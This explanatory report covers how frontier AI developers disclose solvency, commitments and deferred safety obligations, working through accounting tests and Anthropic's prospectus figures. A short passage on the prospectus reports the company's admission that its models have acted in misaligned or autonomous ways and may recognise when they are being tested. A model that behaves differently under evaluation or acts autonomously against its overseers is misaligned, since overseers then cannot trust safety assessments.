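# Financial disclosure of solvency and deferred liabilities for frontier AI developers

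## What solvency, liabilities and disclosure mean for an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that single out such companies identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Training is expensive, and developers fund it with investors' money, loans, and long-term computing contracts that they expect future sales to cover. Like any other company, a developer can run out of cash. Financial disclosure rules determine what a company must publish about its financial condition, and the question here is whether they should require frontier developers to disclose more than other firms.

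A developer might have to publish a report with three parts. The first would describe the developer's solvency, meaning its ability to pay what it owes. The second would list its deferred safety obligations, meaning safety work that a law, a contract, a published promise or its own safety claim requires and that it has not yet done. The third would state its stop conditions, meaning the events or measurements at which it would halt training, deployment or all operations. A stop condition can be technical (a model passes a test for dangerous biological skill before the safeguards are ready) or financial (cash falls below the cost of closing the company in an orderly way). No government is known to require all three parts.

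A developer short of money may cut the staff who monitor its models and who guard the model weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. It may also be unable to pay damages to people its models injure, and a company that could not pay anyway has less reason to prevent those injuries.

### Two tests of solvency

English law treats a company as unable to pay its debts if it fails either of two tests, which are set out in a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment published by The National Archives. A company fails the cash-flow test if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. It fails the balance-sheet test if its assets are worth less than its liabilities, including debts that may arise later.

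Northfell, an invented developer, has $1 billion in the bank, is owed another $1 billion by customers, and owns chips and data centres that cost $16 billion, so its assets total $18 billion. It owes $11 billion, made up of a $4 billion bank loan due in March and $7 billion of bonds due in five years. Northfell passes the balance-sheet test because its assets exceed its debts by $7 billion. But in March it will have at most $2 billion to repay the $4 billion loan, so it will fail the cash-flow test unless the bank extends the loan or someone lends against the data centres. Conversely, a young developer that has borrowed heavily on long terms and spent much of the money on training can owe far more than it owns and still have enough cash in the bank to last two years.

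Northfell's $16 billion rests on the going-concern assumption that the company will keep operating, which managers must assess and auditors must review. The European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the main EU law on company accounts, lists going concern among its accounting principles and takes purchase price or production cost as the normal basis for valuing assets. That basis is sensible for a firm that will keep using its chips, but a firm that has to sell them quickly gets only what buyers will pay. If Northfell's chips and buildings fetched $6 billion in a forced sale, its assets would shrink to $8 billion against the same $11 billion of debt, and it would fail both tests. In this way, a cash problem can quickly become a balance-sheet problem, and doubt about going concern is often the first public sign.

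### Four items in one developer's accounts

The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* defines a liability as a present obligation that arises from past events and that the company expects to settle by giving up something of value. The Foundation's standards apply in much of the world outside the United States. American rules sort obligations in broadly the same way but use different terms and somewhat different thresholds. Suppose Northfell has four further matters on its books.

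| Item | Northfell's position | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute contract | It has agreed to buy $20 billion of computing over five years; the supplier has delivered none of it | Commitment |
| Lawsuit | Authors claim $600 million; its lawyers expect to win but could lose | Contingent liability |
| Legal duty to report incidents | A statute requires a report after any serious incident; none has happened | Nothing |
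| Published promise | It has said that it will spend $300 million on safety research next year | Nothing |

None of the four adds to the $11 billion of liabilities, but the reasons differ, as do the events that would change this.

The compute contract is a commitment, meaning a contract to buy something in future. Companies usually disclose commitments in the notes to their accounts and do not count them as liabilities until delivery. Neither side has yet performed, so Northfell owes nothing for computing it has not received. Each month's delivery will create a bill, which is an ordinary liability. If Northfell abandons the training run it bought the computing for, and cannot cancel the contract or resell the computing, the unavoidable cost may exceed any benefit still to come. If it does, the contract is onerous under the standard, and Northfell must record the loss. Some computing contracts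 amount to leases of particular machines, and a separate standard covers those.

Northfell could treat the lawsuit as a provision or as a contingent liability. A provision is a liability of uncertain amount or timing that a company records on its balance sheet; US rules call it an accrued loss. A contingent liability is a possible cost that stays off the balance sheet because it is not probable or cannot be estimated. The company describes it in the notes, or leaves it out if the chance of paying is remote. Northfell's lawyers think the company will probably win, so the claim goes in the notes. If a bad ruling reverses their view, Northfell must record a provision in that period. The English balance-sheet test of solvency takes contingent liabilities into account, so a court could give some weight to the claim even though Northfell's balance sheet omits it.

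The legal duty to report incidents does not itself create a liability. Northfell will have to pay staff to watch for incidents and write them up for as long as it stays in business. But accounts describe a company's position on one date, and the standard excludes future operating costs, including those the law imposes. The IFRS Foundation gives the example of a factory that must fit smoke filters. The owner could avoid the expense by changing how the factory works, so there is no present obligation and no provision. If Northfell had already hidden an incident and would probably have to pay a fine for it, however, the fine would belong on the balance sheet.

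The promise of research money is the hardest of the four. International rules recognise a constructive obligation, a duty that a company creates through its own practice or published promise when other people come to rely on it. The company can owe this duty to the public at large, which seems to suit a promise about safety well. In March 2024, however, the committee that interprets the standards considered a similar case, in which a manufacturer publicly undertakes to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 60% over nine years and to offset the rest. The committee concluded that the manufacturer records nothing when it makes the statement, even if the statement is specific enough to bind it. Money for cleaner factories is a cost of future operations, and it buys equipment that the company will use. The manufacturer records a provision only later, as it emits the gases that it promised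 to offset.

Northfell's research budget resembles the cleaner factories. The company will pay researchers next year and receive their work in return, so it has nothing to record today. If Northfell had instead promised to pay $5 million to an independent safety fund for every model it releases, each release would probably create an obligation to pay under the committee's reasoning, provided that the public had good grounds to rely on the promise. The accounting depends on whether the event that the promise refers to has happened, not on how important the promise is to anyone's safety.

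### Deferred safety obligations, sorted by source

Ordinary accounts leave out most unfinished safety work, so a report meant to show it would need a separate category. "Deferred safety obligation" is such a category, and it is broader than any accounting term. It doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a developer may have postponed the work for good reasons, or the work may not be due yet. It is useful to sort these obligations by what requires the work, because that determines who can insist on it.

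Some obligations come from law. If a statute gives Northfell two weeks to report a serious incident and the report is a month late, a regulator can demand the report and perhaps impose a fine. Other obligations come from contracts. A hospital group that uses Northfell's model may have a right to a security audit by June. If the audit is delayed until December, the hospitals can sue or leave, but other people may never hear about the delay.

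Published promises are a third source. Many are in a developer's safety framework, the policy that states which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Northfell's framework promises a full set of cyberattack tests before each release, but the company has released a model with half of the tests unfinished. Outsiders can see the promise but may not be able to see that the tests are unfinished, and their power to enforce the promise varies by jurisdiction. A statute that requires developers to follow their own frameworks turns a promise into a legal duty, so the categories can overlap.

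The last source is the developer's own claim that a model is safe. Northfell might say that its model is fit for release because a monitoring program catches nearly all attempts at misuse. That is true only while the monitor works on the current version of the model, so Northfell needs to test it again after every update, whether or not it promised to. An outsider would need to know the whole safety argument to list the work it depends on. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, defines "AI safety debt" as the cost of closing every gap between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs, which can include gaps that no law, contract, promise or claim mentions.

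Only a few of these obligations would ever appear in the accounts, mostly as the cost of failing to meet them. A late report may lead to a fine, and a missed audit may lead to damages. A lapsed promise or an untested monitor usually leads to no payment, so an investor who read all of Northfell's accounts would not learn of it.

### Who has to publish accounts

Whether an outsider can read a company's accounts depends on where the company is and whether it is listed, meaning that its shares trade on an exchange. Shares in a private company change hands only by private agreement.

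The European Union requires accounts from both public and private limited companies. Its directive gives the reason that such companies offer third parties no safeguard beyond their net assets, which is true whether or not their shares are traded on a stock market. Shareholders in a limited company do not have to cover its debts, so anyone who deals with it has an interest in knowing what it owns and owes. Member states must ensure that companies publish their annual statements within twelve months of the balance-sheet date, although they may grant exemptions to smaller firms.

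Britain has a similar rule. Companies House, the national company registry, publishes the accounts of all private limited and public companies. Private companies must file within nine months of the end of their accounting period, and public companies within six. Small firms can file less, but a large company must file full accounts with a strategic report and an auditor's report. A private company counts as large unless it meets at least two of three limits: turnover up to £54 million, a balance-sheet total up to £27 million, and up to 250 employees. Any company that trained frontier models in Britain would far exceed these limits. However, an American developer's British subsidiary files its own accounts, which need include little about the parent's finances.

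In the United States, by contrast, private companies generally publish no financial reports, as the law firm guide Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule* explains, and most start to report only when they choose to go public. However, one rule can force a private company to report. *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), guidance from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a company must register and report once it has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people whom the rules treat as wealthy or expert enough to look after themselves).

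A large company can easily stay under that threshold. Holders of record are the names on the share register, as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes, so an investment fund with a thousand clients can count as one holder. Companies may also leave out employees who received their shares through a compensation plan. A developer with 5,000 such employees and 300 funds on its register would count 300 holders and could stay private at any valuation. The threshold used to be 500 holders of any kind, according to Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Registration requirements for securities* shows that Congress last changed the general rule in 2012, the year it also excluded employees' shares.

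Listed companies have much heavier disclosure duties. A listed American company files audited annual accounts and quarterly reports, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the financial information in them. It must also report certain events, such as signing or ending a major contract, often within four business days. The SEC publishes all these filings immediately. These duties now apply to Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but not to OpenAI, which has filed confidentially for a listing and postponed it.

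Even the listed company's duties may become lighter. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly (Cahill, *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*). A second proposal that month would reserve the fullest duties for companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands and at least 60 months of reporting behind them, up from $700 million and 12 months (Mondaq, *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*). The 60-month condition matters more here than the money, because it would let a newly listed developer of any size disclose less for its first five years. In a letter opposing the plan in its current form, the law professor Georgiev (2026) points out that companies in the lighter class could drop risk factors from their periodic reports. These passages tell investors what might go wrong, so a developer would naturally mention unfinished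 safety work there.

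## What frontier developers report about their finances now

Among the leading standalone American developers, only Anthropic has published full accounts. It first did so on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Until then, outsiders had to piece together its finances from other companies' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings between 1 January and 17 July that named Anthropic, none of them Anthropic's own. SpaceX had disclosed what Anthropic paid it each month for computing, and TeraWulf, a data-centre company, had disclosed a twenty-year lease in Kentucky. Broadcom, a chip designer that had guaranteed $29 billion of debt for Anthropic's benefit, referred only to "a customer" in its filing but named Anthropic in its press release.

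Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft of its prospectus, in five amendments and in the public version, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). It filled in the table on 2 November and raised the total slightly on 10 November. That total was the largest number in the document, and investors had seventeen days to examine it before trading began on 19 November. Auditors do not name the matters they found hardest to check until a company's first annual report, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Anthropic's auditor has not yet named them.

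### Anthropic's cash and its paper losses

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, Mint reported from the prospectus. Together these came to $131.7 billion. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it had used up less than $10 billion of investors' money. Yet it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the six months ending that day.

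Most of the $80.748 billion loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes $72.388 billion of it to a change in the value of the notes and similar instruments, and reports an operating loss, the loss from running the business, of $693 million. The remaining $7.7 billion or so also lies outside operations. Anthropic's cash flow over the same half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion according to the newsletter thezvi.

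A rising valuation produces a loss because accountants treat the notes as a debt and revalue them. Suppose that Northfell, the invented developer with $18 billion of assets and $11 billion of debts, also owes $2 billion on notes that the holders can swap for 2% of its shares, and that investors value the company at $100 billion. A year later they value it at $400 billion. The same 2% is now worth $8 billion, so Northfell records the notes at $8 billion and reports a $6 billion loss, though no cash has moved. Its liabilities have risen from $13 billion to $19 billion while its assets are still $18 billion, so it fails the balance-sheet test. When the holders take their shares, the $8 billion debt disappears and the company passes again.

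Anthropic has recorded this kind of charge every year as investors raised its valuation: $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). By 30 June its accumulated losses were $132.9 billion, of which thezvi notes that $113.2 billion came from revaluation. The other $19.7 billion is a much better measure of how far the company's costs had exceeded its income.

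Since a November amendment to the prospectus, the notes can no longer all be treated as good as converted. thezvi had advised treating them that way, which was reasonable based on the October version. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* explains that Amazon declined to waive a cap on its ownership, so it holds 14.7% of Anthropic and keeps part of its notes. Full conversion would give Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, compared with the roughly 1.9 billion it holds. The remaining notes therefore represent about 1.6 billion shares, worth some $130 billion at the offer price of $83.

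Amazon could presumably demand far less than that in cash, since NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* put its outstanding notes at $6.2 billion. But if Anthropic keeps carrying the notes at market value, every $10 rise in its share price will add about $16 billion to its reported losses, and every $10 fall will produce a gain of the same size. A developer whose prospects were getting worse would then report better results, which is a problem for using net profit as a warning of insolvency.

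The operating result is a better guide. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while revenue grew from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, as The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported. One cause of the loss was a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) describes. The other was computing costs, which rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about $9.8 billion in three months, more than Anthropic had spent on computing in the whole first half of the year. Demand exceeded the company's capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at high prices.

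Anthropic's cash and short-term investments barely changed over the summer and stood at about $132 billion at the end of September. The company then raised $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which bought non-voting shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Before fees, that brings the total to about $250 billion, so creditors have no cause to worry about the next few months.

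### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The worry is about later years. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027. The spending runs to 2045. As with Northfell's compute contract, most of the total is not yet a liability because the suppliers still have to deliver.

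Purchase commitments alone, excluding leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the November filing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) described a September draft that listed the agreement with Microsoft at $31.4 billion and the one with xAI at up to $84.5 billion. By late October, the Microsoft figure was $44.9 billion and the xAI figure was up to $120.5 billion.

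Whether Anthropic could exit these contracts in a bad year matters more than their total value. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reviewed the terms one by one. The table lists the largest deals with a stated amount. For Google's deal, it uses the higher figure, which Hindustan Times took from the November filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
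|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only on a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
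| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part: $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |

These seven come to about $643 billion. The rest of the $900.9 billion must be mostly in contracts that Anthropic has not described individually, and long leases on data centres like TeraWulf's probably account for much of it. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed price, mostly for Google's chips, with deliveries between 2028 and 2031.

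The SpaceX contract looks like one of the largest in the table, at a headline $120.5 billion, but it binds Anthropic least. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, in December 2026, the price is about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would pay until the end of June, which is seven months at full price, or about $22 billion. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic cannot count on the capacity either. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, by contrast, Anthropic must pay any shortfall below a minimum spend, even if it doesn't use the machines.

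Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, add that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue and that many customers can cut their spending or leave at any time. Neither a profit figure nor a balance sheet on a single date shows the risk a company faces when its income can disappear within a month but its bills run for a decade.

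### Chips that another company owns

The $161.2 billion Broadcom figure is for rent, which goes toward repaying debt that Anthropic does not itself owe. The debt belongs to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own certain assets and carry the debt that paid for them. The vehicle borrows from investors, buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. It repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent, and the loan stays in the vehicle's accounts.

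Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, arranged the first of these deals in mid-2026. Shortly before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan to raise roughly $36 billion of debt in three layers, with Broadcom backing the safer ones, and to keep all of it off the balance sheet. A second deal followed on 26 October, the day the prospectus came out. Three banks and Blackstone will provide $63 billion for chips and networking equipment that Broadcom will start to deliver in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

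Under Broadcom's guarantee in the second deal, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, the guaranteed amount would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about $43 billion. The resale price is hard to estimate. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips are riskier to lease out again than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them.

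Anthropic's rent will appear on its balance sheet as the chips arrive, because American rules make a tenant record most leases longer than a year as a liability once the equipment is ready for use. Until then, the rent is included among its commitments, so the debt is not entirely hidden. The vehicle changes who owes the lenders and who bears the loss if the chips turn out to be worth little. It also spreads the information across companies, so Cape Fear Advisors had to combine the filings of four other companies to reconstruct the first deal.

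Broadcom has also agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments by buying convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes convert at 85% of the market price, so the financing becomes more expensive when the company is most likely to need it. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add to it, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some defaults could make much of its lease obligation due at once and could limit its use of the $42 billion to pay. This matters for solvency because a single missed payment could make years of rent due immediately.

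### How long Anthropic's money would last

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could meet its commitments. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due between October 2026 and December 2030, according to The Standard. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first year, and the rest averages $116 billion a year from late 2027 on. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs, $250 billion would cover these payments for about two and a half years.

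Anthropic has revenue, but it also has to pay staff, sales partners and other expenses. Excluding computing and the donation charge, its operating expenses in the third quarter were about a third of revenue. We assume that this ratio holds, so that two-thirds of revenue can go to computing, and that the company buys no computing beyond what it has already contracted for.

In one scenario, Anthropic's revenue stays at $16.96 billion a quarter through 2030. In a second, it stays at that level until the end of 2027 and then jumps to $195 billion a year. That is the midpoint of the $190 billion to $200 billion that the company is aiming for in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

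| October 2026 to December 2030 | Growth stops | Target met in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $288 billion | $670 billion |
| Two-thirds of it, for computing | $192 billion | $447 billion |
| Cash and investments after the share sale | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Committed payments | $448 billion | $448 billion |
| Left at the end of 2030 | −$6 billion | $249 billion |

If growth stopped now, Anthropic could pay its committed bills for about four years and would run out of cash around the end of 2030. If it met its target, revenue alone would almost cover the payments. The target is not extreme by recent standards. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that the same rate for four more quarters would bring in about $200 billion, though it expects growth to slow.

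The four-year estimate is uncertain. If $100 billion of the deals without a fixed price also fell due by 2030, the money would run out about a year sooner. But if Anthropic stopped growing, it would have little reason to keep SpaceX's machines, and giving notice in 2027 could save it more than $70 billion by the middle of 2029, provided the $447.5 billion includes their cost. Anthropic also had about $15 billion in unused bank credit at the end of September, and Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches computing milestones. None of this allows for a fall in revenue, which is the main risk to creditors in a business with few long contracts.

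Anthropic's computing contracts are another reason to take the second column seriously. In the third quarter, the company earned about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that rate, $195 billion of annual revenue would require about $115 billion of computing a year, almost exactly the average annual amount it has contracted to pay from late 2027 to 2030. The company seems to have bought enough computing to meet its revenue target. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that a developer that bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and then earned $800 billion would fail, with "no hedge on Earth" to save it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* repeats the remark alongside the company's warning that its margins will fluctuate as new computing arrives.

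### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI's own publications don't contain the data needed for the same calculation. Its audited figures for 2025 were leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them in June 2026. As Cape Fear Advisors set them out, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. It lost $20.92 billion on its operations and $60.4 billion overall. As with Anthropic, the gap between the two losses, about $39 billion, reflects the revaluation of notes and special shares as the company's valuation rose.

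OpenAI ran an operating loss in 2025, spending $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent about $1.04 per dollar in the first half of 2026 but about $2.80 a year earlier, so the difference between the companies may mostly reflect how quickly these ratios change. OpenAI's revenue is now running at close to $50 billion a year, according to PYMNTS, and it expects to spend around $750 billion on computing through 2030, Mint reports. Those numbers suggest that OpenAI is making a bet of similar size to Anthropic's. To say how long OpenAI could keep paying, an outsider would need its current cash balance and a schedule of what it owes and when. OpenAI will not have to publish either until it makes its prospectus public.

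According to the leak, about half of OpenAI's total costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of it, and about 9% of its revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. Similarly, Anthropic made 48% of its first-half revenue from sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are also its suppliers and investors. A supplier that is also an investor may tolerate a late payment, but it may also stop lending and supplying at the same time.

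xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, and SpaceX listed in June 2026. Investors therefore see xAI's affairs through the accounts of a company that also launches rockets. One passage of the SpaceX prospectus, which Willison (2026) reproduced, describes the agreements under which Anthropic rents space in the Colossus data centres, where xAI was training Grok 5. Anthropic was then to pay $1.25 billion a month. SEC staff noticed that SpaceX had not filed the agreement as a material contract and asked it to explain what thought it had given to doing so. At the later price of $3.1 billion a month, a competitor is paying SpaceX about $37 billion a year and may leave on 90 days' notice. The contract belongs in any estimate of xAI's ability to pay, as it does in Anthropic's.

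Google DeepMind's own finances are even less public. It is part of Alphabet, which had a market value of about $3.5 trillion in November 2026, and whether it can go on operating depends on what Alphabet chooses to spend. Alphabet does not separately report even a contract as large as Anthropic's with Google. Cape Fear Advisors found it only within a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with no customer named. An outsider can easily check the solvency of such a developer's parent company, but can learn almost nothing from it about the budget for any one piece of work.

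### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic discusses safety at length in its prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages. In the first, the company admits that its models have acted in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. Elsewhere it refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The company also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers.

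Anthropic limits its liability in its terms of service but told investors that it could still have to pay for what its models do, and that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be so large that no insurer would cover it, Mint reported. The sums above do not include any such claim. A company could have $250 billion and pay all its computing bills but still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award after a severe enough accident.

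Anthropic's prospectus describes its safety work but gives very few figures for it. The company divides its main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research has no separate line and presumably falls under research, along with the training of new models. Readers can't work out safety spending from computing use either, because Anthropic runs its machines as one shared pool and, as Tom's Hardware found, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The prospectus gives the monthly price of the SpaceX contract but not whether safety spending rose or fell in the quarter when computing costs pushed the company back into loss.

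Postponed work is even harder to find. Anthropic can write a full and honest risk factor about misaligned models without listing any tests it has yet to run. The closest it came to disclosing an unfinished safety task was in the 2 November amendment. According to The Standard, Anthropic said there that it was "considering" a change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that would require people to review decisions in some research and development processes. Anthropic had not yet committed to the change.

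The newsletter writer thezvi thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's readiness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises, but thezvi reads the company as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Amodei in October asking the company to delay its listing until it had fully dealt with concerns about safety and governance. The sale went ahead in November, at $5 a share above the top of the advertised range.

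## The view that existing accounting and securities rules are enough

Some regulators would accept a prospectus that doesn't list unfinished safety tests. They think companies must already tell investors whatever matters to them, and that a separate list would mostly bury important facts under unimportant ones. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, is the most prominent person to hold this view. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee considered a recommendation to require companies to define what they mean by AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. Atkins rebuffed the idea at the meeting because agency rules already require such reporting when it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

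In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025), speaking for himself and not for the Commission, argued that a technology's novelty matters less than whether the current rules give investors the material facts about it. The committee still approved its recommendation, which does not bind the SEC. In a 2026 speech quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, Atkins said, "Prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology," and warned that disclosure without a limiting principle can obscure more than it reveals.

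The argument depends on what "material" means. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose that investors value Northfell at $400 billion, and that each year it has a 1-in-200 chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is $2 billion a year, which a reasonable shareholder would want to know about. A very unlikely event can therefore be material if it is bad enough, so developers would find it especially hard to justify leaving the worst risks of AI out of a prospectus.

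Anthropic's draft prospectus gives this view some support. Although no AI-specific rule applied to it, the company told investors that a model's ability to recognise a test is a "significant limitation" on safety assessments, The Indian Express reported. The company also said that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled staff, and that the returns on this research are unclear. Companies have a strong reason to be this frank, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue the company if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a required fact, without having to prove intent to deceive.

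### The tests in the accounting standards

Financial statements follow more exact rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the US rules and numbers them by topic, so "ASC 450" means Topic 450 of its Accounting Standards Codification. The international rules on the same matters are mostly in IAS 37, and those on going concern are in IAS 1.

| Question | US rules | International rules |
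|---|---|---|
| When does a company record a possible loss? | When it is probable, meaning likely, that the company has already incurred a liability, and it can reasonably estimate the amount (ASC 450-20) | When a past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and a reliable estimate is possible (IAS 37) |
| What if it knows only a range? | It records the best estimate, or the bottom of the range if no figure is better than another | It records the best estimate, which is the midpoint if every figure is equally likely |
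| When does it only disclose the matter? | When a loss is reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than likely, or when it cannot estimate a likely one | When payment is possible but not probable, or when it cannot measure the amount reliably, unless the chance of payment is remote |
| Which duties to retire an asset count? | Legal duties tied to a tangible long-lived asset (ASC 410-20) | Legal and constructive duties (IAS 37) |
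| What about fixed future purchases? | Notes describe certain contracts that the company cannot cancel (ASC 440-10) | The company records a loss on an onerous contract (IAS 37) |
| How far ahead do managers test going concern? | One year from the date the company issues its accounts (ASC 205-40) | At least twelve months from the balance-sheet date (IAS 1) |

International accounting rules treat a loss as "probable" if its chance is above 50%. American rules give no percentage, but accountants commonly take the word to mean 70% or more. A developer that thinks it has a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would therefore record the cost under international rules, but only describe the case in its notes under American rules.

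The American tests predate frontier AI. FASB issued the test for loss contingencies in 1975 and the newest test, for going concern, in 2014. No amendment in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed them. The international rules are changing slightly more. From 2027 the going-concern paragraphs move from IAS 1 to IAS 8, though the test stays the same. In November 2024 the International Accounting Standards Board also proposed rewording IAS 37's test for when an obligation exists.

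### How the copyright claims became a recorded cost

Anthropic's dispute with book authors shows the rules working as their defenders hope. The authors sued in 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by storing more than seven million books in a central library, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to pay $1.5 bn to settle authors' lawsuit*. A trial to set damages was scheduled for December, and the damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

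Anthropic was then a private company, and what it recorded that summer is not public. But the range of possible damages shows how much the choice of rule can matter. American copyright law generally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range for wilful infringement. If half a million works had qualified, roughly the number the settlement later covered, the damages would have been between $375 million and $75 billion. A company that expected to lose, and had no better estimate, would record $375 million under the American rule. Under the international rule, it would record about $37.7 billion if it thought every figure in the range equally likely. In practice, Anthropic's lawyers would have had some idea of a likely settlement, and the company would have recorded that figure under either rule.

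Anthropic agreed on 5 September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). Payment was now likely and the amount was known, so the cost belonged on the balance sheet. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026) reported that the company paid $300 million during 2025 and carried the other $1.2 billion as a current liability on 30 June 2026. The court did not approve the deal until July, but a company can record a liability before payment is certain.

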